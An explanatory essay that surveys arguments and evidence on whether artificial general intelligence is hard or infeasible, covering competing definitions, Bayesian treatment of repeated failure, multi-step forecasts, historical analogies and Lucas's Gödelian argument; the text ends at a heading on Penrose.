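# Is Artificial General Intelligence Hard or Infeasible? The Arguments and the Evidence

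## What "hard" and "infeasible" mean for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks, such as arithmetic or chess, but an AGI would differ from them in its breadth. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how a small group of researchers rallied around the term in the 1990s, a lean decade for the field. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines a nutcase.

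AGI has since become a corporate goal. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. Some researchers looked at the same model and put AGI some years off. Others hold that systems of this kind will never reach AGI, and a few hold that no computer will. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they mean different things by "general intelligence" and "cannot".

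### How the verdict changes with the definition

OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to Jawa Pos' *Jensen Huang Sebut AGI Telah Hadir, Nvidia Siapkan 400.000 Cip Baru* (2026). A system could meet this definition and still fail at some of that work. Google DeepMind's stricter definition requires an AGI to have all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. A system that lacked just one of these abilities, such as continuing to learn from experience, would not qualify, however much paid work it could do.

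In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from very little experience. The skills it already has count for little, according to Bakshi's summary in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). A machine that had to read most of the internet to become a competent accountant might meet OpenAI's definition and still score poorly on Chollet's measure.

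Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. By the loosest one, AGI already existed in 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of that year were general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate scales, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Brockman thinks the industry has reached AGI as OpenAI defines it, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, thinks that Astra falls short even of OpenAI's standard, as 凤凰网 reports. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the 1990s group, takes a view closer to Chollet's and tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more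 compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better.

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI a very badly defined term. Standards also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports. He does not call them AGI now because they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

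Some of the drift is towards superintelligence, meaning a machine well beyond people. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had completed with Claude, and Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no machine yet has full "level-5" driving ability, which most 17-year-olds pick up in about twenty hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. LeCun's reply has much more force if the list of tasks includes driving and housework than if it covers only what a person can do from a desk.

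### Generality relative to tasks and a budget

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning without a list of tasks and a budget. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule, and B is a budget of computation, memory, examples, time and calls to outside tools. Changing T, μ, Π or B can change whether the same system passes.

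He uses this to reject several one-line definitions. "Human-level" fails because people differ enormously and nobody has fixed which people, tasks or aids to count. "Able to solve any problem" fails because some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that is not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure can solve it even with unlimited time and memory. "Able to learn anything" fails because all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable pattern in the world, so a method that is good at finding some patterns is bad at finding others. A learner is useful because of its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that help it find some patterns more easily than others.

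Majumdar then proves that whether a system counts as general depends on the mix of tasks. If a system does better on one task than on another, and the pass mark is set between the two scores, the system counts as general in a world made up only of the first task but not in a world made up only of the second. This is correct, but a single task is not a reasonable test of generality, and the theorem does not show how much the verdict would change between two mixes that sensible people might propose.

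A second theorem concerns small changes to the mix of tasks. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 4%. If a little over 1% of the mix is replaced with a task the system cannot do, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes can stop a system from qualifying. His proof supports a weaker claim, because it requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that is already close to the limit, and one that failed on 0.1% of tasks would have a margin of almost five percentage points.

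None of this counts against building an AGI. People fail on many tasks too, so by the same theorems no person is general in the absolute sense. Majumdar concludes that unqualified claims about AGI are undefined, not false. The phrase "most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people" becomes usable once someone specifies which tasks, how well, and with what resources.

### A route and the goal

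A route is a specific way of trying to build AGI. One route is to scale up language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text piece by piece. Another would be to copy the wiring of a brain into a computer. Much of the argument about whether AGI "can" happen is really about scaling up language models.

In the spring of 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models will get there, or in his words, "it is going to go to AGI". LeCun thinks they won't. He holds that language models are not intelligent and are not what child-like learning needs. But he is working at AMI Labs on a technology meant to replace them, so he plainly doesn't think the goal itself is out of reach.

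The two kinds of verdict need different evidence. One working AGI, however built, would prove the goal feasible. The failure of one route proves nothing about the rest, so proving AGI infeasible requires an argument that covers every route, including those nobody has thought of. Bakshi argues that general intelligence has to meet twenty-three separate requirements, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and that no single advance in design and no amount of scaling alone can meet them all. This is a verdict on scaling alone, not on AGI in general, and he concludes that a longer research programme is needed.

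A route to AGI can also change while keeping the same name. In 2020, a "language model" was a program trained only on text. By 2026, the products sold under that name could use other software to make up for their weaknesses. Someone who forecast in 2020 that pure text prediction would never reach AGI may be right even if a descendant of those models reaches it. In that case, we would learn little from the forecast about what people can build.

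### Four senses of "cannot"

People who say that AGI cannot happen may mean that it is logically impossible, like a general solution to the halting problem. No amount of money or future discovery could change that. This claim needs a proof that machines can't do something people can do. The halting problem doesn't provide one if people can't solve it either.

Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature but not a law of logic. Light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to cross a metre, so no computer will ever send a signal that far in two nanoseconds. To show that AGI is physically impossible, someone would have to find something that human-level thinking requires and no artefact could have, such as a certain speed, a certain density of components or a special process in living tissue.

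Other tasks are possible for a machine in principle but intractable, because the computation they require grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice. Suppose a planner has to find the best selection from a set of items by trying every one. Ten items allow 1,024 selections. A hundred allow about 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them each second would need some 40,000 years. Twenty more items would multiply that time by about a million. Faster computers barely help, but a better method might, and so might accepting a good answer instead of the best one.

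In the weakest sense of "infeasible", building general intelligence requires more money, data or time than anyone can realistically muster. An example would be a training run that needed a thousand times more text than people have ever written. Such limits can hold for a decade and then ease, because prices fall and methods improve.

Anything logically impossible is also physically impossible and unachievable in practice, but the reverse isn't true. People often give evidence for a weaker kind of impossibility than the one they conclude. Here, "infeasible" means not achievable by a given route with any resources people could realistically muster, even if it is possible in principle. "Hard" means achievable, but slow or expensive. A system could lack some ability today in either case.

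### Guerzhoy's taxonomy of sceptical arguments

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit each one invokes. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, uses human-level language as his standard, meaning output that people, including experts, could not tell from a human's in any setting. He distinguishes five claims.

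- **Not computable.** No computer program could produce human-level language. The physicist Roger Penrose argues this way about AI in general from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.
- **Intractable.** A program could do it, but at a hopeless cost. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed to the frame problem, the job of working out, after each event, which of one's beliefs still hold. In its general form the cost of that job explodes.
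- **Not learnable.** A suitable program exists and would run fast enough, but a language model won't find it from a realistic number of examples with a realistic amount of computation. Guerzhoy reads LeCun this way: a system needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and training on text does not supply one.
- **Not representable.** The model has no room for the required mechanism, whatever its training. An n-gram model, which picks each word by looking at a fixed number of words before it, cannot add two numbers of any length. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues drew on this comparison in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots".
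- **Not a computation at all.** Human language is a different kind of thing from what a computer does. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone cannot, even in principle, lead to its meaning.

If human-level language is not computable, is intractable, or is not a computation, then no digital computer will achieve it, which rules out general intelligence on any ordinary plan for building it. If it is merely not learnable or not representable by a language model, another kind of machine might still achieve it. Within the first two groups, Guerzhoy also separates people who say that a limit exists, and so need a proof, from people who only conjecture that one may exist. He finds that even the arguments he can state precisely are far from proven, usually because the science of human thought is too undeveloped, or because the mathematics covers the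 worst case of a problem and people mostly face ordinary cases.

Real arguments rarely fit just one of these categories. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors make arguments that fall into three. They say ChatGPT is incapable of moral thinking, which Guerzhoy reads as a claim that such thinking is not computation. Their example of a sentence that ChatGPT would misparse concerns what the program can represent, and their remark that a child learns a language from very little data concerns learning.

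Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprisingly large number of these arguments are about learnability, even when their wording suggests something stronger. He bases this on universal approximation theorems, which suggest that a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. So when a critic says that language models have no world model, the network's capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle, and the critic must mean that training won't find one.

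Part of this result comes from how he sorts claims. He files any claim that language models lack a certain mechanism under learnability by default, and any claim that they cannot produce a certain output under representation. He would therefore misclassify a critic who meant that the network cannot represent the mechanism. By his labels, about half of the eleven authors or teams he discusses make a learnability claim somewhere, which supports saying "many" but not "most".

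Still, the finding changes the debate. Whether something is learnable depends on the amount of data and computation available and on the learner's inductive bias, all of which differ from one learner to another. A child who picks up grammar from a few million words shows that some learner can do it with that much data, so a proof that language models can't would rule out only that approach.

### Who holds which position

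Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith are at the most sceptical end. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that no computer will ever match human intelligence, for mathematical reasons. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that systems like language models cannot reach AGI by learning, but Guerzhoy disputes the proof. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is towards the other end. The Decoder reports that he told an audience in May 2026 that AGI is possible within five years.

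| Position | Holders | Date | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for any computer | Landgrebe and Smith | 2025 | The goal |
| Intractable by learning from data | Van Rooij and colleagues | 2024 | A route: machine learning of the language-model kind |
| Closed to language models, open to other designs | LeCun | 2026 | A route: language models |
| Possible within about five years | Hassabis | May 2026 | The goal |
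| Already here | Huang, Brockman | September 2026 | The goal, and for Brockman the language-model route as well |

Fewer of these positions conflict than it may seem. LeCun and Hassabis could both be right if a new design arrives within five years. Van Rooij and colleagues could be right about learning from data even if Landgrebe and Smith are wrong about computers. LeCun and Brockman do contradict each other, at least if they mean the same thing by "text model" and "AGI".

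Several people who hold these views also have money at stake. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that when Huang declared AGI in a post, he credited Nvidia's hardware and said Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of the company's systems. Hassabis and Brockman lead companies that sell language models, and LeCun is building a rival to them.

Legg falls between the last two rows of the table. In September 2026 he gave a 50% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" by 2028. By late November he had raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, after a series of scientific results that AI models contributed to, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of those results had not yet passed independent checks.

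## How evidence can tell a hard route from an infeasible one

When Legg raised his estimate after a run of scientific results, he treated those results as more probable if AGI is near than if it is not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. To update, you multiply your previous odds by this ratio. If someone gives odds of 3 to 1 that a route is feasible, and then sees a result that is twice as probable if the route is infeasible, their odds should fall to 3 to 2.

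Even a striking observation barely moves the odds when the likelihood ratio is near one. For example, a company might train its largest model yet and find that it still can't run a business unaided. That failure was certain if the route is infeasible, and perhaps 95% likely if the route is feasible but hard, because most attempts at hard things fail. The ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the failure is only very weak evidence that the route is infeasible.

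### What a long run of failure is worth

Many failures together can be stronger evidence, but less than one might expect. Suppose someone thinks a route has a 10% chance of being infeasible. If it is feasible, they think the effort it needs is equally likely to lie in any of ten orders of magnitude (ten successive tenfold increases). People then work through five of the ten, a hundred-thousandfold increase in effort, without success. This failure was certain if the route is infeasible, and had a 50% chance of happening if it is feasible, because half of the range is still untried. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so the odds of infeasibility rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability from 10% to about 18%.

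If the prior probability that a route is infeasible is p, and k of n orders of magnitude have been searched without success, the probability that it is infeasible becomes p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − k/n)). The probabilities below are for k = 5.

| Prior that the route is infeasible | Range of 6 orders | Range of 10 orders | Range of 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 18% | 13% |
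| 50% | 86% | 67% | 57% |

Two people who agree on the prior and the history can still end up at 13% and 40%, because one thought the search might be long and the other thought it would be nearly over by now.

If the top three of the ten orders need more effort than people could ever muster, they count as infeasible too. The prior for infeasibility is then 37% rather than 10%, and it rises to 67% after five failed orders. Much of the dispute about a route can therefore be an unstated disagreement about how much money, data and computing power people could realistically find.

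The example spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude of effort rather than over amounts of effort, and its conclusion depends on this choice. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about problems of unknown difficulty, defends it. He argues that if you can't guess even the order of magnitude of the effort required, your expectations should be roughly flat on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same chance of success. A doubling covers only 3% of a ten-order range. If researchers failed across the first five orders, then doubled the field's total work and failed again, they would have reason to raise the probability of infeasibility only from 18% to 19%. If the probability were instead spread evenly over amounts of effort, the first five orders would make up a hundred-thousandth of the range, and failure there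 would barely change the probability of infeasibility.

Cotton-Barratt treats the flat scale as a rough approximation because researchers usually know more than that they have not succeeded yet. Nobody thinks spending another $100 today will finish fusion power today, although a flat scale gives that a small chance. If people know a slow, repetitive method that would certainly work, its cost puts an upper limit on the difficulty.

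Repeated failure can also make a researcher more doubtful that a route works but more hopeful about the next attempt, without contradiction. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. Likewise, as the route to AGI in the example becomes less likely to work, the chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds rises from 9% at the start to about 16% after five failures.

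The argument so far assumes a single route. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed budget of effort among several approaches without knowing which ones are good or how hard the problem is. A failure could then mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Failures by twenty teams are therefore much weaker evidence about the goal if the teams all used the same method than if they used different ones.

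### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied similar reasoning to the actual history of AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of the field. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by 2036.

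Laplace proposed that after N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(N + 2). Treating each year as a try, 64 years without AGI gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. He replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability" that the user must choose, guided by other ambitious technologies that a serious field of science was trying to build. He favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. In the version he mostly uses, a starting chance of 1 in X becomes 1 in (X + n) after n failed years. A chance of 1 in 300 in 1956 therefore falls only to 1 in 364 by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

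He also tries giving a 20% starting weight to AGI being impossible. The last column below gives his results, and the two columns before it follow from the same formula.

| Chance of AGI in the first year, if possible | Chance of 64 years without AGI, if possible | Likelihood ratio for "impossible" | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 1.06 | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 82% | 1.2 | 23% |
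| 1 in 100 | 61% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 43% | 2.3 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 8.1 | 67% |

People who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy should have lost the most faith by 2020, while anyone who expected it to take centuries has learned almost nothing from the wait. Davidson finds the jump to 67% implausible and counts it as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. This is a little circular, since he chooses the probability partly by whether he likes the result, but he says openly that he is adjusting each in light of the other.

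The answer also depends on what counts as a try. The central estimate for 2036 is 4% if each try is a calendar year. It rises to 15% if each try is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems, because that computation was growing so fast that many tries would fit into the next few years. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

One reader of the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson explains in his report that the trials are a convenience, and that the whole model can be read as a spread of guesses about the total effort AGI needs, much like the ten orders of magnitude above. That answers the objection about trials, but the guesses still need a basis, and he admits that choosing comparable technologies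 is highly subjective. His model also deliberately leaves out what AI systems can and can't do, so it gives only a starting point based on time and spending.

### Why steady progress is ambiguous too

Early progress, like failure, may not show whether a goal is hard or infeasible, because a curve that will level off below the goal can at first look almost the same as one that will reach it. Suppose people score 100 on an imaginary measure and a first system scores 1. One hypothesis is that scores double every year without limit, and the other is that they start out growing at nearly the same rate but can never pass 60.

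| Year | Unbroken doubling | Levelling off at 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 1.97 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.2 | 12% |
| 4 | 16 | 12.8 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 21.1 | 52% |
| 7 | 128 | 41.1 | 211% |

If measurements are typically off by about 10% and the scores fall exactly on the doubling curve, the likelihood ratio in favour of unbroken growth is only about 2 after three years, even though scores have risen eightfold. It rises to about 25 after the fourth year and over 100,000 after the fifth. Nearly all of the evidence arrives once scores on the levelling curve would have reached about a fifth of its ceiling. Before that, the data are consistent with both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

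Real cases are harder than this example. A ceiling at 95 would still keep the route short of the goal, but the ratio after four years would be about 4 instead of 25. The example also gives both curves a known starting speed. Someone free to adjust that speed can make the levelling curve fit the early points even better, which delays the point at which the two curves diverge clearly.

A curve that has flattened isn't conclusive either. Scores on a test stop rising when a system gets everything right, whether or not it could do harder things. Or one method may have stopped improving just before another replaces it, as has happened several times with computer chips. A score above a claimed ceiling would be strong evidence against that ceiling, because a limit of 60 rules out a score of 70. A sceptic who names a limit in advance therefore makes a much more useful claim than one who says only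 that progress will slow.

### Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

Instead of fitting curves, some forecasters list everything that would have to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten events. They give these probabilities:

- 60% that people invent the necessary algorithms;
- 40% that AI systems can learn faster than people do;
- 16% that running one costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker;
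- 60% for cheap, capable robots, and 46% for a massive expansion of chip and power production;
- 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% for avoiding derailment by regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply their probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They expect this to be substantially more likely after 2043, and they distinguish such AI from AGI that is superhuman but expensive. So even if their figure is right, it is evidence that the goal is hard and slow to reach, not that it is infeasible.

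Small errors in the same direction can also change the figure a lot. Ten steps that multiply to 0.4% have an average (geometric mean) of about 58% each. At 80% each, they would multiply to 11%, and at 90% to 35%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people tend to find middling probabilities reasonable, so a long list of slight underestimates makes a total that is far too low seem persuasive.

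Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the outset, and a forecaster has to account for that when estimating his chance of passing the fifth.

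Steps towards AGI are correlated in the same way. If running costs collapse, more people will want to use AI, and companies will have more reason to build chip factories and power stations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum discussion of the estimate, includes this objection and the authors' reply. They agree that the steps are strongly correlated but say their 46% for chips and power already allows for this because it assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Without that assumption, they would put it much lower. Multiplying probabilities is valid when each one assumes the earlier successes, but it is unclear whether anyone can reliably estimate ten such probabilities in a row. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field has no set of resolved forecasts against which to check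 its methods.

Substitutes are a bigger problem for the estimate than correlation. In the same discussion, one critic calls the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires everything to go right even though a surplus in one area could make up for a shortfall in another. Far better algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap chips. The critic compares the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average as 1 in 32, by requiring each to be above its own average, when the true chance is 1 in 2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reject the comparison because they multiply conditional probabilities. But conditioning does not account for substitutes. Suppose that, when at least one of the ten steps fails, there is still a 5% chance of reaching AGI some other way. The total is then 0.4% plus nearly 5%, or about 5.4%, almost all of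 it from possibilities that are not on the list. Their list also includes five kinds of bad luck but no matching good luck, such as a boom in investment.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake. If ten alternative routes are independent and each has a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. But if they would all fail for the same reason, the chance is nearer 10%.

A long list of requirements does not always make AGI less likely soon. Davidson compared versions of his model that give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research but require different numbers of independent achievements. With his central first-trial probability, the chance by 2036 was 4.2% for a single achievement and 6.9% for a hundred. Requiring many achievements makes success very unlikely in the early decades, which shifts more of the probability to later ones. The result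 depends on not knowing how many of the achievements are already complete, and evidence that several separate ones remained could lower the estimate.

Solomon Shalom Lijo argued in 2026 that four obstacles together rule out reaching AGI with current methods in under ten years. The obstacles are energy and computation, the long development and accumulated culture behind human minds, the ability to generalise from causes and bodily experience, and the lack of any clear specification of what exceeding human intelligence would mean. He considers none of them decisive alone, but claims that any plausible fix for one makes new demands on at least one of the others. He calls this compound infeasibility, though the argument does not multiply probabilities. He does not claim that AGI is impossible in principle.

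This avoids the objection about independence, because Lijo argues that the obstacles depend on each other. But his argument works only if that dependence always makes them harder to overcome, and some fixes would plausibly ease two problems at once. A model that learned as much from a tenth of the examples would probably need less computation and less energy as well. Part of his evidence is also already out of date. He cites the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments on which the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% under its standard conditions. To his credit, Lijo lists three results that would refute him, including thresholds for learning from few examples and for transferring skills without retraining. But he also claims that the burden of proof lies with the other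 side until one of these results is achieved, which doesn't follow. Their absence supports him only to the extent that we would expect to have seen one by now if he were wrong.

### Four older technologies

People tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without fuel. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for them. Failed attempts alone could not show that such machines were impossible, because a later design might have worked. Physicists settled the question in the 1840s, when they established the law of conservation of energy from measurements of heat, motion and electricity. A perpetual motion machine would have to produce energy from nothing, so the law rules out every design. An argument that AGI itself is infeasible would also have to rule out every design.

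Alchemists failed for even longer to turn base metals into gold, which is possible, but not by chemistry. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around an atom, but what makes an atom gold is the 79 protons in its nucleus, which no furnace or acid can change. Nuclear reactions can change them. In 1941, physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury, which has 80 protons, with fast neutrons. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, near-collisions between lead nuclei produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold between 2015 and 2018. The decisive evidence was an understanding of the mechanism, which explained both why chemistry had always failed and what would work instead. Although physics allows it, making gold is still hopeless as a business.

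Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, but not that a machine could carry a person, because the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 25 kilograms. In the years before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling a flying machine in every dimension increases its weight eightfold and its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. His geometry was correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine that flies about 1.4 times as fast can carry the doubled load if its engine is powerful enough for its weight. Otto Lilienthal's gliders had already carried a man in the 1890s, which left power and control as the open problems. The Wright brothers settled the argument in December 1903 by flying a working machine. In disputes about AGI, the human brain is the existing example, as birds were for flight,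 and the same question arises about how much the example shows about what a machine can do.

Fusion power also has an existence proof. The sun runs on fusion, and the United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, so physicists know that fusing light nuclei releases energy. Building a power station has proved much harder. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. After some seventy years of work, fusion's record of failure looks much like that of an impossible machine. Physicists nevertheless don't conclude that fusion power is impossible, because they know what a reactor must achieve. In the 1950s John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, to give back more energy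 than it takes in. Engineers can therefore measure how far each experiment falls short. AI researchers have no agreed threshold of this kind, so when one model beats another, they can't say how far the better one still is from AGI.

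## Arguments that no computer program could be generally intelligent

A few philosophers and scientists believe they have arguments that rule out every possible AGI program, including designs that nobody has thought of yet, just as the conservation of energy rules out every machine that would produce energy from nothing. The best-known argument relies on a theorem of mathematical logic, and a more recent one relies on the mathematics of complex systems such as brains, economies and the weather.

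### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system consists of starting statements (axioms) and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic.

For any such system S, he showed how to build an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". Suppose S could prove G. Then S could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation, and this would contradict G. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

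Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His argument runs as follows:

1. A computer applies definite rules to definite starting points, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. A machine that matched the human mind would have to be able to do arithmetic, and S would have to be consistent.
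3. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

One could add G to the machine's axioms, but Lucas replies that this makes a different machine with a different unprovable sentence. A programmer could have the machine keep adding each new unprovable sentence, but that instruction is itself a finite rule, so the enlarged system also has an unprovable sentence. Random choices don't help, because a machine that chose its steps without restriction would produce false statements, and one that chose only among valid steps would still be working within a formal system.

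Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that people make mistakes too, and that outdoing one machine is not the same as outdoing all machines at once. Lucas replies that he only has to outdo the particular machine his opponent names as equal to the mind, which he can do by finding a true sentence that the machine cannot prove.

### Why most logicians reject the argument

The weakest step is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and a machine running S can prove this too. To assert G outright, the person must also know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and Lucas concedes that people have no absolute proof of its consistency either. A person who has read the machine's program may therefore be no more able than the machine to establish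 that G is true.

Even experts can find it very hard to judge whether a formal system is consistent. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, points out that the logician Gottlob Frege built a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Others worked for decades with a version of set theory by W. V. Quine without knowing whether it was consistent, and understanding Gödel's proof could not settle the question for them.

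A program equal to a human mind would be even harder to judge. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that such a program might be so complicated that nobody could work out its sentence G. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives Lucas's answer that other mathematicians and computers could help him work it out. Even with that help, someone would have to know that the program was consistent.

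People might also be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence G, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Lucas thinks people can't be such machines, because when they notice a contradiction in their beliefs, they usually drop one side of it and don't go on to believe every statement. But a program can also revise its conclusions. Human reasoning might contain a contradiction that never shows up in ordinary use, as errors in large programs often don't.

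One of these replies assumes that people are consistent but can't prove it, and the other assumes that they are inconsistent. Krajewski observes that one of the two assumptions must be true, and Lucas's argument fails either way, so the disagreement among his critics doesn't help his defenders.

Krajewski also argues that anyone who uses this method ends up with an inconsistent set of answers. Suppose Lucas has a fixed rule that, for every consistent machine, gives a sentence the machine can't prove. A machine can follow a fixed rule, so some machine M produces exactly the sentences that Lucas would give as answers. If his opponent proposes M and M is consistent, Lucas has to reply with a sentence that M doesn't produce, but M produces all of his replies. M must therefore be inconsistent, and so must Lucas's answers, because they are the same sentences.

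Lucas later said that his opponent must first vouch for the consistency of each machine. But Krajewski shows that no mechanical procedure can list all the consistent machines and no others. If the opponent could always vouch correctly, he would have a power that no machine has, and Lucas would be assuming what he set out to prove.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that nobody can ever solve. He later told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist. People might even discover it by experiment, he said, but they could never prove that it was equal. According to Krajewski, most mathematical logicians now think Lucas's argument is wrong.

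Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would do little to rule out AGI. It would prove only that a given machine couldn't assert one very long sentence about its own program. Lucas accepts that engineers may be able to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and to outdo people at it, and denies only that one machine could do everything a mind can.

### Penrose's appeal to unknown physics

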